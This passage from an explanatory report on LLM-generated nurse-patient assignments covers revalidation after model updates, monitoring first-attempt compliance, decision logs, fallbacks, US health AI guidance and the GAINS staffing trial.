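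| New or changed rule | The checker's own tests, then replay and hard cases under the new rule |
| New ward | The whole sequence |
| New records software or data format | A silent run |

Strictly, the count of clean runs restarts at zero after a change to the model. In the seven weeks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, one ward would have made 147 assignments, about half the 299 it needs. A hospital should therefore insist on a fixed model version that the provider can't replace without notice, and use replays to test a new version quickly. The replay set should include every request that has gone wrong. The hospital should also hide some of the other requests from the staff who edit the prompt, much as the radiotherapy researchers kept their test days separate.

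Performance can also decline without any deliberate change, for example because the ward starts to take sicker patients. Retries can hide the decline. Suppose compliance per attempt falls from 95% to 80%, with three tries allowed. The share of requests that get a compliant assignment falls only from 99.99% to 99.2%. But if the checker misses 2% of violations, the share of accepted assignments that contain a violation rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The ward should therefore monitor compliance on the first attempt, where the decline is easy to see.

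### A log that can explain a decision

Suppose a nurse finds at noon that Ana has both P1 and P9. The record may have lacked P9's isolation status at 6:30, the checker may have lacked R7, or the charge nurse may have swapped two patients after the check. Each cause needs a different remedy. Asking the model again won't identify the cause, since it may give a different answer. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* recommends labelling every output with the question, the sources and tools used, the model version and a confidence estimate. *STEP* (2026), a system for running silent trials in pathology, keeps enough information to reconstruct how it processed each case.

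For an assignment, the log should hold:

- the exact prompt, and the staff and patient records as they stood when the program sent it
- the versions of the model, its settings, the rules and the checker
- every attempt, including rejected ones and timeouts, with the checker's full report
- what the charge nurse saw, when she saw it, what she changed and why
- the final assignment, and any later changes during the shift

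Such a log contains sensitive information about patients and staff, so the hospital must limit who can read it.

### When part of the system fails

If the system has no accepted assignment by its deadline, the program should alert the charge nurse, who makes one by hand. If only the model has failed, the checker can still test her assignment. If the checker has failed, the program shouldn't release anything automatically, and a second person should check her assignment against the written rules. If the patient or staff records are missing or out of date, neither the model nor the checker is reliable, and the ward has to work from its printed list and what the outgoing nurses know.

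Reusing the previous shift's assignment is a poor fallback when the system is unavailable, because the nurses have changed and some of the patients may have too. The hospital can test its fallback by switching the system off on a quiet day and timing how long the ward takes to produce an assignment. It should also keep the last version of the system that passed its tests, in case an update causes problems and has to be reversed.

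### Guidance from health bodies

The main guidance in the United States is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025 by CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. Its definition of health AI includes scheduling. It recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool, test it on local data, monitor it after launch and report safety incidents. It also recommends that hospitals agree with vendors on how they will learn about updates that might call for an unplanned check.

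The guidance calls for more frequent checks on tools that drive clinical decisions than on tools for administrative tasks. A hospital would be wise to apply the stricter standard to choosing P1's nurse, even though the task may look administrative, because a mistake could leave a chemotherapy patient with an untrained nurse. CHAI's risk tool rates scheduling as medium risk for its distance from the patient, and as low risk for human oversight if an expert always reviews the output. The low rating seems generous, given how often the radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

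The guidance sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't say how many test cases are enough. In May 2026, CHAI (2026) released more detailed governance playbooks covering eight areas, including risk assessment and managing outside vendors. The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification, and Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it. The certificate covers how an organisation governs and monitors AI and doesn't validate any individual tool (24x7, *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*), so a certified hospital could still have a staffing system that breaks rules.

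It is also not well known how hospitals follow such advice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after deployment, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### The GAINS trial

The University of Hawaii has registered a trial called Generative Artificial Intelligence Nurse Staffing (GAINS) at the Queen's Medical Center. Its model forecasts how many staff each unit will need, using past staffing, admissions and discharges, and acuity scores. The system then recommends where to send nurses from the float pool, who have no fixed unit, but doesn't assign them patients. The registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), describes the model as generative AI but doesn't specify whether it is an LLM.

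The plan covers four years and 660 participants. The researchers will first survey nurses about burnout and work out which factors the model should use. They will introduce the system for float-pool nurses in the second year and for nursing assistants in the third, and repeat the survey after each stage. The primary outcomes include burnout and whether interviewees find the system practical and acceptable. The researchers will also compare target staffing with actual staffing and track spending on overtime and travel nurses, who work on temporary contracts.

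The trial isn't randomised, and everyone will know when the system is in use. If burnout falls, the system could be the cause, but so could a pay rise or a quieter year. The entry doesn't list broken rules, overrides or patient outcomes among its measures. It gives the trial dates as April 2026 to March 2029, but the researchers last updated it in May 2025, when they had not yet begun recruiting.
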